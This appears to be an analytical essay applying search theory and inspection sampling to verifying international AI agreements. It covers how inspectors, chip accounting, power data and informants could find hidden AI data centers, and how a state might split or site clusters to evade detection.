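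Inspectors in this example have a quick viewer that detects a theft only when all the pins are gone, a slower camera that detects it when at least 30 percent are gone, and a scanner that can detect one missing pin but needs 7 minutes for each assembly. To have a 90 percent chance of detection whatever the thief does, they need 172 checks with the viewer, 543 with the camera and 379 with the scanner. These take about 53 hours in total, which Krieger and colleagues call unrealistic. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, uses the same principle of making many crude measurements and a few sensitive ones.

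The owner of hidden AI chips has a similar choice. An agreement might aim to detect 100,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, which a state could put in five sites of 20,000 or 100 sites of 1,000. If all the sites are among the 500 on the list, using 100 sites instead of five helps the state only if it reduces q from 0.8 to about 0.04. Small sites are harder to recognize from above, but 1,000 AI chips would be hard to hide from an inspector inside the site.

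Two of the Agency's assumptions fit data centers poorly. In planning inspections, it normally assumes that a thief takes the same amount from every falsified item. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* explains that it also normally assumes all the items in a group hold the same mass of nuclear material. Data centers vary greatly in size, and one large site could hold all 100,000 chips. Suppose 20 of the 500 listed sites are big enough for that. Fifty visits at random would have an 8 percent chance of finding a single large violation. If the inspectors visited all 20 large sites and 30 of the others, they would have an 80 percent chance of finding one large violation and a 23 percent chance of finding at least one of five small ones. Their chance of detection in the worst case would rise from 8 percent to 23 percent.

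The formula also assumes that N is known. Inspectors can count the assemblies in a pond, but they can't be sure they have counted all of a country's buildings that could hold a data center.

### Inspection in proposed AI agreements

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes inspections that could start immediately if states granted access. International inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips stayed in place. The proposal relies more on tracking chips through the supply chain than on finding secret data centers, which it describes as likely to be difficult.

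Declarations and chip counts would give inspectors N, the number of declared sites, which depends on the smallest site the agreement covers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together, so even fairly small sites may need monitoring. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training over many places with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that verification must cover small data centers too. If including small sites raised N from 500 to 5,000, the chance that 50 random visits would find at least one of five violations would fall from 34 percent to 4 percent.

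Counting chips in the declared halls won't reveal any behind a false wall. A declared data center is a convenient place for a hidden room because it already has power and cooling, and satellite analysts expect to see them there. Inspectors could compare the building's outside dimensions with the rooms they had walked through, and its power and cooling equipment with what the declared chips need. These checks would raise q for declared sites. A small hidden room in a large building might use so little power that it falls within the power estimate's margin of error, so the wall measurements could matter more.

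Inspectors need a different right to visit undeclared sites, since the state will say that a suspected building is not a data center. Baker and colleagues suggest checking for hidden data centers through whistleblower programs, national intelligence and staff interviews, but rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. These methods can add a building to the list, but confirming the suspicion may still require a visit, which the state can refuse. Baker and colleagues note that other states could presume a violation if a state refuses a visit, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation.

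How much a refusal reveals depends on how often an innocent state would refuse. If states refuse 60 percent of requests to visit real hidden data centers and 10 percent of requests to visit innocent sites, a refusal multiplies the odds of a violation by 6. A 20 percent probability of a violation then rises to 60 percent. If the site is a military base, innocent states might refuse half the time, and the probability would rise only to 23 percent.

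States could measure q before they signed anything by running a trial like the one described for satellite analysts. A host government would hide racks of chips in its buildings, and inspectors would try to find them. If the inspectors found the chips on all of 20 independent visits, the result would show with 95 percent confidence only that q was at least 0.86, and it would apply only to the kinds of hiding place the host had tried.

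Inspection rights give inspectors access to sites, but not p, the probability that a given site contains the hidden data center. If a single hidden data center is equally likely to be at any of 5,000 sites, p is 0.0002 for each. If inspectors who visit the right site detect it with probability q = 0.8, each visit has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of finding it. A tip that raised p to 0.3 for one building would give a visit there a 24 percent chance of success, the same as visiting 1,500 sites chosen at random without the tip.

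## Searching with intelligence, supply records and power data

A tip that points to one building can save inspectors more than a thousand random visits. Such tips come from informants, intercepted messages, purchase orders and electricity bills. Most of these sources do not sweep an area as an aircraft or a satellite does. An informant can report a data center inside a mountain that no searcher has looked at. Inspectors can learn from a gap in a chipmaker's sales records that chips are missing, but not necessarily where they went.

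### Cueing one search with another

The US Navy had a similar source during the Cold War in SOSUS, a network of fixed underwater listening arrays that could detect a Soviet missile submarine from far away. According to the INFORMS profile of Stone, the Navy then sent an aircraft to drop a field of sonobuoys, or floating listening devices, which had to detect the submarine again and determine its position. Using one source of information to decide where to use another is called cueing.

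On these flights, by Stone's account, his firm's planning program roughly doubled the chance of detection compared with the manual method. SOSUS cued the searches under both methods, so the doubling measures what better planning added to a cue. The cue itself probably added much more. But if crews could choose their method, the harder searches may have been done mostly with one of them, which would skew the comparison.

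A submarine moving at 10 knots can be anywhere within 240 nautical miles of its reported position a day later, so search aircraft had to hurry. A data center's address stays correct for years, so there is time to check a tip against satellite images before anyone asks for a visit.

In the theory's terms, a cue changes the location distribution. Take the government that put the probability of a hidden facility at 0.2 and thought the coast the likeliest place for it. An informant now reports that trucks are delivering industrial cooling equipment to a closed mine in the mountains. Suppose that such a report has a 30 percent chance of arriving if the facility is in the mountains, and a 2 percent chance otherwise, because people buy cooling equipment for many reasons. Bayes' rule gives:

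| Possibility | Probability before the tip | Chance of such a tip | Probability after the tip |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facility on the coast | 0.120 | 2% | 0.094 |
| Facility on the plain | 0.060 | 2% | 0.047 |
| Facility in the mountains | 0.020 | 30% | 0.234 |
| No facility | 0.800 | 2% | 0.625 |

The probability that a facility exists rises from 0.2 to 0.375. If one exists, the chance that it is in the mountains rises from 10 percent to 62.5 percent. Searchers with two units of effort who follow Koopman's rule would now put 1.46 into the mountains and 0.54 into the coast, and would find an existing facility with probability 0.58. If they ignored the tip and kept to their old plan, that probability would be 0.24.

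Some sources raise the probability that a facility exists without changing the relative probabilities of its possible locations. Suppose 20,000 chips never reached the customer who ordered them, and such a shortfall is five times as likely if the state has a hidden data center as if it doesn't. The probability that it has one then rises from 0.2 to 0.56. This gives the government more reason to search, but the coast is still twice as likely as the plain to contain the data center.

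A purchase order can identify the buyer of chips without identifying the building that houses them, so it narrows the search only if analysts know which sites the buyer uses. In ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, researchers who had read thousands of procurement documents from the Chinese military concluded that it was acquiring advanced American chips.

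*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that intelligence agencies first identify the people and organizations most likely to do forbidden research, then look for their projects by examining chip rentals and hiring and by interviewing researchers and those close to them. The location distribution would then cover organizations instead of provinces, at least until someone learned a project's address.

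### A constant rate of leads

Nobody can schedule a leak. The natural model is that useful leads about an existing facility arrive at random, at a constant rate λ. If none has arrived so far, the chance of one in the next short interval dt is λdt, and the reasoning behind the random search law gives the probability of at least one lead within a time T:

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

If λ is 0.2 a year, the probability is 63 percent after five years and 86 percent after ten. As in a random search, past failure doesn't affect the chance of success in the next interval, so each additional year adds less to the cumulative probability.

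The aircraft that searched 10,000 square kilometers at random also had a rate of 0.2, but per hour, calculated as its sweep width times its speed, divided by the area (10 × 200/10,000). A planner can measure the sweep width in a trial, read the speed off an instrument and take the area from a map. An informant has no track, speed or lateral range, so a planner can't calculate λ from such measurements and has to estimate it directly.

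The rate would be constant only if everyone who knows about the facility had a small, steady chance of talking, independent of what the others did, and the number of such people stayed the same. But that number would change. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that setting up and running a data center takes many people, from AI researchers to air-conditioning technicians and hardware vendors. Most of the construction workers leave once the building is finished.

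Suppose that each person who knows has a 1 in 2,500 chance of producing a useful lead in a year. If 2,000 people spend two years building the facility, λ is 0.8 a year during construction. If 200 people then run it, λ falls to 0.08. With a changing rate, the exponent is the sum of the rates over time:

| Period | Chance of at least one lead |
|---|---:|
| Two years of construction | 80% |
| Construction and the next eight years | 89% |
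| Ten years of operation only | 55% |

The last row applies to a facility that the state finished before anyone began looking for it. A planner who used the average rate for facilities watched since construction would expect 89 percent for this facility too.

People's chances of talking aren't independent either. One leak may encourage others or prompt a crackdown. Workforces also differ, and one that has leaked nothing for years is probably less prone to leaks than most. If λ is as uncertain as the sweep width was in the k = 1 case, the chance of hearing nothing is 1/(1 + λT) instead of e^(−λT), where λ is now the average rate. After 15 years at an average rate of 0.2 per year, that chance is 25 percent instead of 5 percent.

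*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that whistleblowers would be likely, because states would sign the agreement only if worry about AI were widespread. This is plausible for the public at large, but the staff of a secret site are not a random sample of the public, and some may be unable to speak safely.

A trial to measure λ would need secret sites whose staff believed they were deceiving a rival, and the organizers might have to wait ten years for the result. History is a poor substitute because secret projects that never leaked are missing from the record, so an average over the known projects is too high.

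False leads also make each unchecked lead weaker evidence. If ten false leads arrive every year whether or not a facility exists, and a real facility adds 0.2, one unchecked lead multiplies the odds of a facility by only 10.2/10, so a lead is of little use until it is checked. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, argues that AI will flood the information environment with noise and disinformation, and that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where intelligence officers will operate. If so, there would be more false leads and fewer true ones, and a rate estimated from past decades may not last. The article still concludes that human sources will become more important, because AI may also undermine the security of electronic communications.

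### Chips made minus chips located

Accountants can look for hidden chips by taking the number made, subtracting those they have located and those that owners have scrapped, and asking where the rest are. Splitting the chips up doesn't help the owner, which is a major advantage over satellite images. If 100,000 chips are missing, the gap in the count is the same whether they are in one building or twenty.

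In a recent count reported in *How to Catch a GPU*, researchers could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the company that owned them. Many of the other 4.5 million could probably be traced too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper bound on the size of any hidden cluster.

The bound is loose because small errors in two large totals become a large error in the difference. If each total had an independent standard error of 5 percent, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.3 million chips. If investigators set the threshold for an alarm so that errors alone would trigger it 5 percent of the time, a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would raise the chance of an alarm to only 6 percent. To catch the cluster 95 percent of the time at the same rate of false alarms, they would need to reduce the gap's standard error to about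 30,000 chips, or 0.15 percent of production.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) tallies which companies own the leading chips, but Epoch AI's list of known chip clusters covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of computing power in early 2025. Its later database of data centers covers 46 percent. Customs data can help assign chips to countries, as in the import database listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

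Matching individual chips to records would avoid most of the statistical problem. If every chip has a serial number and inspectors must see either the chip or proof of its destruction, they will notice a missing chip no matter how many millions of others are present. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* prefers such tracking partly because a state that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000. Records that begin at the factory work well for future chips, but they help less with the millions already sold or with a factory that underreports its output.

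Governments can start monitoring AI computing without waiting for an agreement. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to do so unilaterally and that the Commerce Department track US chip sales.

### How much chip smuggling comes to light

Chip smuggling is a rare case in which detections can be compared with an estimate of the total. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many were smuggled in anyway. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. By the end of 2025, indictments and press investigations had produced evidence of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips.

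The estimate combines two models. The first starts with the alleged diversions, discounts them for false or overstated claims, and scales them up for cases nobody noticed. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one handles. Reporting suggested between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each handling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

| Estimate | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | 300,000 as a share of the median |
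|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diversion model | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million | 57% |
| Resale model | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million | 43% |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | 45% |

The 45 percent figure is probably too high as an estimate of the share of smuggling that investigators detect, because some of the alleged chips may never have reached China. The same division gives 19 percent at one end of the combined interval and slightly more than 100 percent at the other, which is possible for the same reason. Epoch AI's diversion model assumes a median detection rate of 25 percent. A quarter of 530,000 is about 130,000, so the model's figures are consistent only if roughly half of the alleged chips reached China.

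The 25 percent figure is an assumption, influenced by detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. Epoch AI gives it a range of 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. At 10 percent, the same evidence implies eight times as much smuggling as at 80 percent. The resale model provides a partial check because it uses mostly different evidence, but its range is even wider. Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two models, which makes the combined interval narrower than either model's, and too narrow if the models share errors.

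Earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk broadly agree with Epoch AI's. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Epoch AI based much of its resale model on the Center's work and ChinaTalk started from the Center's figure.

Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversions. One is an indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Subtracting one figure from the other for this single company leaves a gap of about 50,000 chips, which is hard to interpret because Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. Without these two cases, the evidence would amount to about 30,000 H100-equivalents.

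The detection rate for chips differs from the probability of discovering a hidden data center. If ten independent shipments supplied the data center and each had a 25 percent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one would be exposed is 94 percent. If all ten went through one well-run front company, the chance could be close to 25 percent. Investigators who caught the company might then learn of every earlier shipment, as Epoch AI points out, but possibly only after the chips were running.

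### Power generated minus power accounted for

The same subtraction works for electricity in principle. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents that draws 150 to 200 megawatts uses between 1.3 and 1.8 terawatt-hours a year, which is less than 0.02 percent of the roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours China generates annually. The accuracy of national power statistics is unclear, but an error of even 1 percent could hide more than 50 such clusters.

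Much larger projects could also go unnoticed in a big region's power totals. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers expanding planned sites in Abilene, Texas, and Homer City, Pennsylvania, to 7.4 gigawatts each. The additional power would be only about 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity and 6 percent of Pennsylvania's.

Subtracting predicted load from measured load works better at a single substation than across a whole country. In a country with 1,000 substations, investigators might predict the load on each one with a standard error of 15 megawatts. If the errors are independent, the national error is about 470 megawatts, and a hidden cluster drawing 30 megawatts would be too small to detect in the national total. At its own substation, the cluster raises the load by two standard errors. An alarm set at that level would catch it half the time and would also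 go off at about 23 substations without a hidden cluster. Local power data can therefore cue a search by giving investigators a short list of places to check.

Parshall considers such a cluster, with 20,000 chips drawing about 30 megawatts, concealed at an industrial site. If the site generates its own electricity, the cluster's consumption won't show up on a retail meter, and investigators would have to look for it in the plant's energy balance. They would need the plant's cooperation or very good spies to compare the fuel going in with the products and exported power coming out.

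An owner could also divide the chips into clusters too small to notice. Parshall counts about 235,000 sites that could host a 16-chip cluster drawing about 24 kilowatts. Random inspections would then have to replace the power data. If there were 130 such clusters, Parshall calculates, fewer than 3,000 inspections a year would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The formula for random visits gives about 5,350 visits for that probability, so at that rate the search would take about two years, even if inspectors never missed a cluster they visited.

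The method will weaken as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites performance per watt improving by about 1.6 times a year. At that pace, computing that takes 30 megawatts today would take less than 3 in five years, well within the 15-megawatt error at the imaginary substation.

### How much computing a state could divert

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, tried to estimate what would escape all these methods together. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, imagines the United States and China agreeing to slow AI development. A supplement estimates how much computing power China could secretly divert if it started one year before the deal and both sides were competent. It estimates that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (80 percent interval) "without the US getting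 unambiguous evidence of violation", according to a passage a reader quoted in the discussion of *Plan A*, the group's list of topics for further research. The median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

The method is mainly accounting. Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that most chips are in giant data centers that are hard to hide, and that investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia. He says they could locate 98.5 percent of chips. The remaining 1.5 percent is slightly above the top of the supplement's range.

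In the scenario, as Hamamoto (2026) describes it in *What Is AI 2040?*, companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, investigators have accounted for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's computing, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. About 1 percent of sales remain untraced, mostly because of smuggling and scrapped chips. Satellite images reveal half of that, and governments offer money and amnesty for the rest.

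Those thresholds imply a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents, so the supplement's range is roughly 280,000 to 3.9 million. Even the low end would be a large facility today.

A state could divert 1 percent without producing "unambiguous evidence" and still leave suspicious gaps that its rival noticed but couldn't prove were violations. The estimate also covers only the diversion. The median of 1.5 million makes no allowance for later detection, even though the chips would need power, buildings and staff for years afterward.

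In a comment on *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A* about those later stages, one of the scenario's authors expected a covert project to have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The team's best guess was a 10 percent chance that such a project would match top human experts before 2040 without being detected. That figure combines the chance of staying hidden with the chance of making enough progress, so it can't be used as a detection probability.

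Epoch AI's smuggling estimate gives some reason to think the supplement's range is optimistic. Its median of 660,000 H100-equivalents was about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, more than twice the top of the range. The comparison is imperfect because the smuggling took place over more than a year and under weaker enforcement, and it supplied many buyers instead of one secret project. But the supplement's lower figures depend heavily on the United States enforcing its rules much better than it has so far.

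The AI Futures Project says in *Plan A* that its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain. In *Additional Research for Plan A*, one author adds that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has started to speed up AI research.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman disputes the claim that the scheme would work without trust. He argues that the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations of computing power, the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and the rules for judging evidence. His point about declarations is the strongest objection to an estimate based on accounting. If a chip factory secretly made 2 percent more chips than it declared, investigators could locate every declared chip without detecting the extra ones.

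## When the owner chooses how to hide the facility

A data center's owner chooses its site, but Koopman's rule treats the probabilities in the three-province example (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) as if the facility's location were an accident, like a wreck's. An owner who can guess those probabilities can build in the mountains, where searchers with two units of effort never go.

Search theorists were late to study targets that choose how to hide. Hohzaki explains that early work concentrated on the searcher's decisions because submarines were slow compared with the forces hunting them. In 1974 Morse thought the theory of searching for active evaders could not yet be applied to any real situation. According to the INFORMS profile of Stone, his colleague John Kettelle developed a substantial theory of how to hide but never published it. The mathematics is fairly simple, though, for a target that picks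 one hiding place and stays there.

### A plan that works wherever the facility is

Suppose the searchers want the same minimum probability of detection, P, in every region. If they spend effort fᵢ in region i, they detect a facility there with probability 1 − e^(−aᵢfᵢ), where aᵢ is larger in regions that are easier to search. To reach P they need an effort of t/aᵢ in each region, where t = −ln(1 − P). These efforts must add up to the total, F, so the largest t they can afford is F/Σ(1/aⱼ). The plan is therefore

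fᵢ = F × (1/aᵢ) / Σ(1/aⱼ)

and the guaranteed probability of detection is

P = 1 − e^(−F/Σ(1/aⱼ))

Any other way of dividing the same effort gives some region less, and the owner could build there.

In the three provinces every aᵢ is 1, so the searchers divide their effort equally and have a 0.487 chance of detecting the facility wherever it is. If aᵢ were 2 for the coast, 1 for the plain and 0.5 for the mountains, they would put 0.29, 0.57 and 1.14 units of effort into them, respectively, and the guaranteed chance of detection would be 0.435. More than half of the effort would go to the mountains because searching is least productive there.

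Nakai proved in *Search Models with Continuous Effort Under Various Criteria* (1988) that the owner can keep the searchers' chance of success from exceeding the guarantee by choosing a region at random with probabilities proportional to 1/aᵢ. The first bit of effort then raises that chance by the same small amount in every region.

Iida, Hohzaki and Sato (1994), in *Hide-and-Search Game with the Risk Criterion*, added the cost of searching. If a find is worth the same everywhere and a unit of effort costs the same everywhere, the search is worth starting only if the find is worth more than the cost of Σ(1/aᵢ) units of effort. That is three units for the three provinces, but would be one if the searchers knew the right province. They also showed that the searchers' best plan is unique and involves no randomness. If the owner has chosen at random in the way Nakai describes, failure doesn't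 change the relative probabilities of the regions, so the searchers can keep dividing their effort in the same proportions.

Searchers do need to choose sites at random when their effort comes in whole visits. Suppose inspectors can make one visit, to a warehouse, a factory or a mine, and would detect the facility with probability 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5 respectively if it were there. They should visit the warehouse with probability 24.5 percent, the factory with 31.5 percent and the mine with 44 percent, according to the formula Hohzaki gives for the simplest game of this kind. They then have a 22 percent chance of finding the facility wherever it is. If they always went to the factory, the owner would use another site.

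### What the guarantee costs

Searchers can also compromise by guaranteeing a lower probability of detection everywhere and dividing the remaining effort by Koopman's rule. The middle row of the table guarantees 0.30:

| Plan | Detection on the coast | On the plain | In the mountains | Average, using 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Koopman's optimum | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.588 |
| At least 0.30 everywhere | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.557 |
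| Equal split | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.487 |

The full guarantee costs 0.10 of the average probability of success. The compromise costs only 0.03 and leaves no province safe for the owner.

Koopman's plan makes sense if the owner wasn't thinking about searchers when choosing the site. For example, a company might have built a data center for ordinary commercial reasons before the agreement, and the state might then have failed to declare it. The equal split makes more sense if the owner knows how the searchers work and can build anywhere. It gives a better chance of finding the facility than Koopman's plan if there is more than a 17 percent probability that the owner foresaw that plan and built in the mountains.

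Governments that disagree about where a rival would build may also prefer the guarantee. If a search that split its effort equally found nothing, any government that began with a 0.2 probability that a facility exists would lower it to 0.11, whatever it believed about the location.

Guarding against the worst case is a poor idea when one hiding place is nearly impossible to search. Suppose the owner could also use a deep mine where aᵢ is 0.05. The searchers would have to devote 87 percent of their effort to the mine, and their guaranteed chance of detection would fall to 8 percent wherever the facility was. They would do better to use another method for the mine and count a facility there as one their sensor cannot detect.

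The guarantee also treats all missed facilities as equally harmful. If a site on the coast could hold twice as much computing power as one elsewhere, searchers who want to limit how much computing power they could miss should put 1.13 units into the coast and 0.44 into each of the other provinces. In the model of Iida and colleagues, searchers should instead put less effort into the coast if a find there is worth more. The model counts only the value of what they find, so they can accept a lower chance of finding the more valuable facility. That may suit a treasure hunter, but under an AI agreement the harm comes from the facility that searchers miss.

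### One large site or several small ones

The owner can also choose how large to make each site. Suppose a site of size s has a sweep width proportional to s^b, where b describes how quickly larger sites become easier to detect. If the owner splits one facility into n equal sites, each site's sweep width shrinks by a factor of n^b, so their total sweep width is n^(1−b) times that of the original.

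Assume that finding one site exposes all the others, and that the sites are placed independently. If C is the coverage for the undivided facility, the random search law gives

chance of missing every site = e^(−C × n^(1−b))

Splitting the facility helps the searchers when b is less than 1, helps the owner when b is more than 1, and makes no difference when b is 1. At a coverage of 1, searchers have a 37 percent chance of missing the undivided facility. If the owner splits it into four, the chance of missing all four sites is 14 percent when b is 0.5 and 78 percent when b is 2.

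The value of b depends on how people search. Under the inverse cube law, the sweep width grows with the square root of the target's area, so b is 0.5 and the owner should keep everything together. Splitting may work better against satellite searches. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites reliably detect data centers of about 10 megawatts or more, but warns that they might miss smaller ones. If detection falls off sharply below that size, replacing a 20-megawatt site with four 5-megawatt sites could greatly reduce total detectability. No single value of b describes such a threshold, but near it the effect is like that of a large b.

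Running several sites usually takes more people than running one site with the same total number of chips, so b is probably below 1 for searches that rely on informants. An owner who splits a facility to escape satellites therefore runs a greater risk of a leak.

The result also depends on whether finding one site exposes the rest. With b at 0.5 and the facility split into four, searchers at a coverage of 1 have an 86 percent chance of finding at least one site but only a 39 percent chance of finding any particular one. If the sites had no traceable connection, the owner would lose 39 percent of the chips on average, compared with 63 percent if all the chips were in one place. Investigators who seize a small site as soon as they find it, without tracing its suppliers, staff and network connections, give up much of the advantage that splitting gave them.

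### What distributed training costs

Splitting a data center is useful only if the separate sites can still train a model together. Training normally requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data over very fast connections. Newer methods need far less communication because each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites combine their results.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulated how much training a developer could do this way. Each simulated site has at most 16 H100-equivalents, the limit above which one proposed agreement would require registration. The sites communicate over ordinary internet connections at 100 megabits per second, and the developer has about two years. The table shows the cheapest arrangement for each amount of training, measured in arithmetic operations.

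| Training computation | Sites | Computing left after losses from distribution | Left after also allowing for model quality | Hardware cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^24 | 2 | 80% | 78% | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 37% | 23% | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 15% | 5% | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 39% | 8% | $3.8 billion |

Most of the loss from distribution occurs because the copies of the model diverge as they train on different data, so averaging them wastes some of the work. In the largest arrangement, pairs of sites share one copy, which reduces this loss. The allowance for quality is needed because the limited memory at each site forces developers to train a model that is too small for the amount of computing they use. A better-proportioned model would reach the same quality with less computing.

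The simulator's figures cast doubt on Rahman's conclusion that distributed training could produce models as capable as current frontier models. Going from 34 sites to 4,706 multiplies the hardware cost by more than 120, but the computing that remains after both losses only triples, to 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about what it took to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Rahman considers the quality allowance too harsh for moderately undersized models, but the largest run uses about 50 times the ideal amount of training for its model's size.

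The figures for large numbers of sites are also extrapolations. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, less than a twentieth of 10^25. Rahman thinks the extrapolations are mostly pessimistic, and that the uncertainty affects the exact costs more than the conclusion that developers could cross the legal thresholds. That seems right for the lower thresholds, since two sites are enough for 10^24 operations, the level above which the proposed agreement would ban training.

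Inefficiency also makes splitting less useful for hiding. At 37 percent efficiency, 34 small sites do the same work as one building with 12.6 sites' worth of chips. Splitting therefore helps the owner only if that building would be more than 34 times as detectable as one small site, which means b must exceed about 1.4 instead of 1.

Rahman assesses six countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
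|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration above a memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

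None of the six methods rates better than medium against a state. Whistleblower programs drop from high to low because one government's rewards and protections don't easily reach people working for another. Traffic monitoring works poorly against everyone because a site can run on less bandwidth than an average American home has.

A registry works well because distributed training needs more chips for the same result, but location checks depend on features that most chips already sold lack. A memory limit would require registration of any cluster with more memory than 16 H100 chips, even if its processing speed fell below the threshold. Rahman estimates that this would raise the hardware cost of a 10^25 run by about half and require about five times as many sites for the same model quality, which would give informants and inspectors more chances to detect it. By November 2026, the draft agreement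 that Parshall studied included such a limit.

Challenge inspections are visits made at short notice. The United States and Russia made 18 a year to each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022. Inspecting one site may produce evidence that leads to the others. But some methods allow training to continue after sites are lost, so Rahman recommends inspecting the whole suspected network in a coordinated way instead of one site at a time.

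### Limits on the owner's choice

The game between searcher and owner assumes that the owner can build anywhere. In practice, a data center needs electricity, cooling, construction work and staff, and each of these rules out some places. Many of the new sites in Epoch AI's database are near major power infrastructure and fiber-optic networks, and 37 of the 99 sites are in five American states. Building at sea is unattractive despite the space available, because large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance.

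The searchers can guarantee a higher probability of detection when the owner has fewer options. If the mountains had no adequate power supply, the searchers could divide their two units between the coast and the plain, and the guaranteed probability would rise from 0.487 to 0.632.

Parshall's figures for the United States show how strongly a cluster's size limits where its owner can hide it. A 20,000-chip cluster could be hidden at only about 50 industrial sites, including refineries, steel mills and semiconductor plants. A 16-chip cluster uses as much power as about 20 households, so it is very unlikely to be in a home. Of 5.9 million commercial buildings, about 943,000 use more power on average than such a cluster. A cluster with its own meter would stand out among them because it draws power day and night, while most businesses use much less after closing. Running it only half the time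 would make it less conspicuous, but the owner would then need twice as many chips and sites for the same amount of computing.

Suppose the owner of 20,000 chips can hide them all in one of the 50 large hosts, or in 16-chip clusters at 1,250 of the roughly 235,000 sites that Parshall thinks could conceal one. Inspectors who never miss a cluster they visit would need 48 random visits for a 95 percent chance of finding the single large cluster, and about 560 for the same chance of finding at least one small one. The number of possible sites rises 4,700-fold, but the number of visits rises only 12-fold because there are more clusters to find. If spreading out the chips cut their efficiency to a quarter, the owner would need 5,000 clusters to do the same work, and inspectors would need only about 140 visits.

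Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. Parshall reports that cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at an estimated 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as a 16-chip cluster. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering parts of its network with the power recorded by its customers' meters, and reduced the annual theft by more than 80 percent. This comparison would not reveal an owner who pays for metered electricity, and a state hiding chips may also control the utility.

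*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats these limits as weaker. It says that many existing data centers have enough power for a cluster of 5,000 chips, and that a state could probably set up hundreds of megawatts of capacity in secret for a distributed training run. The places where companies build openly are also an uncertain guide to where a state would hide a facility, because companies want cheap power and quick construction, while a state that wants secrecy may accept a worse, more expensive site.

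Searchers can still use what they know about power and cooling without guessing what the owner prefers. They can rule out places where a facility of a given size could not run, then divide their effort among the rest so that none is safe. Power limits constrain a large single site most and a 16-chip cluster little, so the searchers need a separate list of possible places for each size. They should also be slow to rule a place out, because if they exclude the mountains for lack of power and the owner has brought in generators, a facility there is as safe as it was under Koopman's plan.
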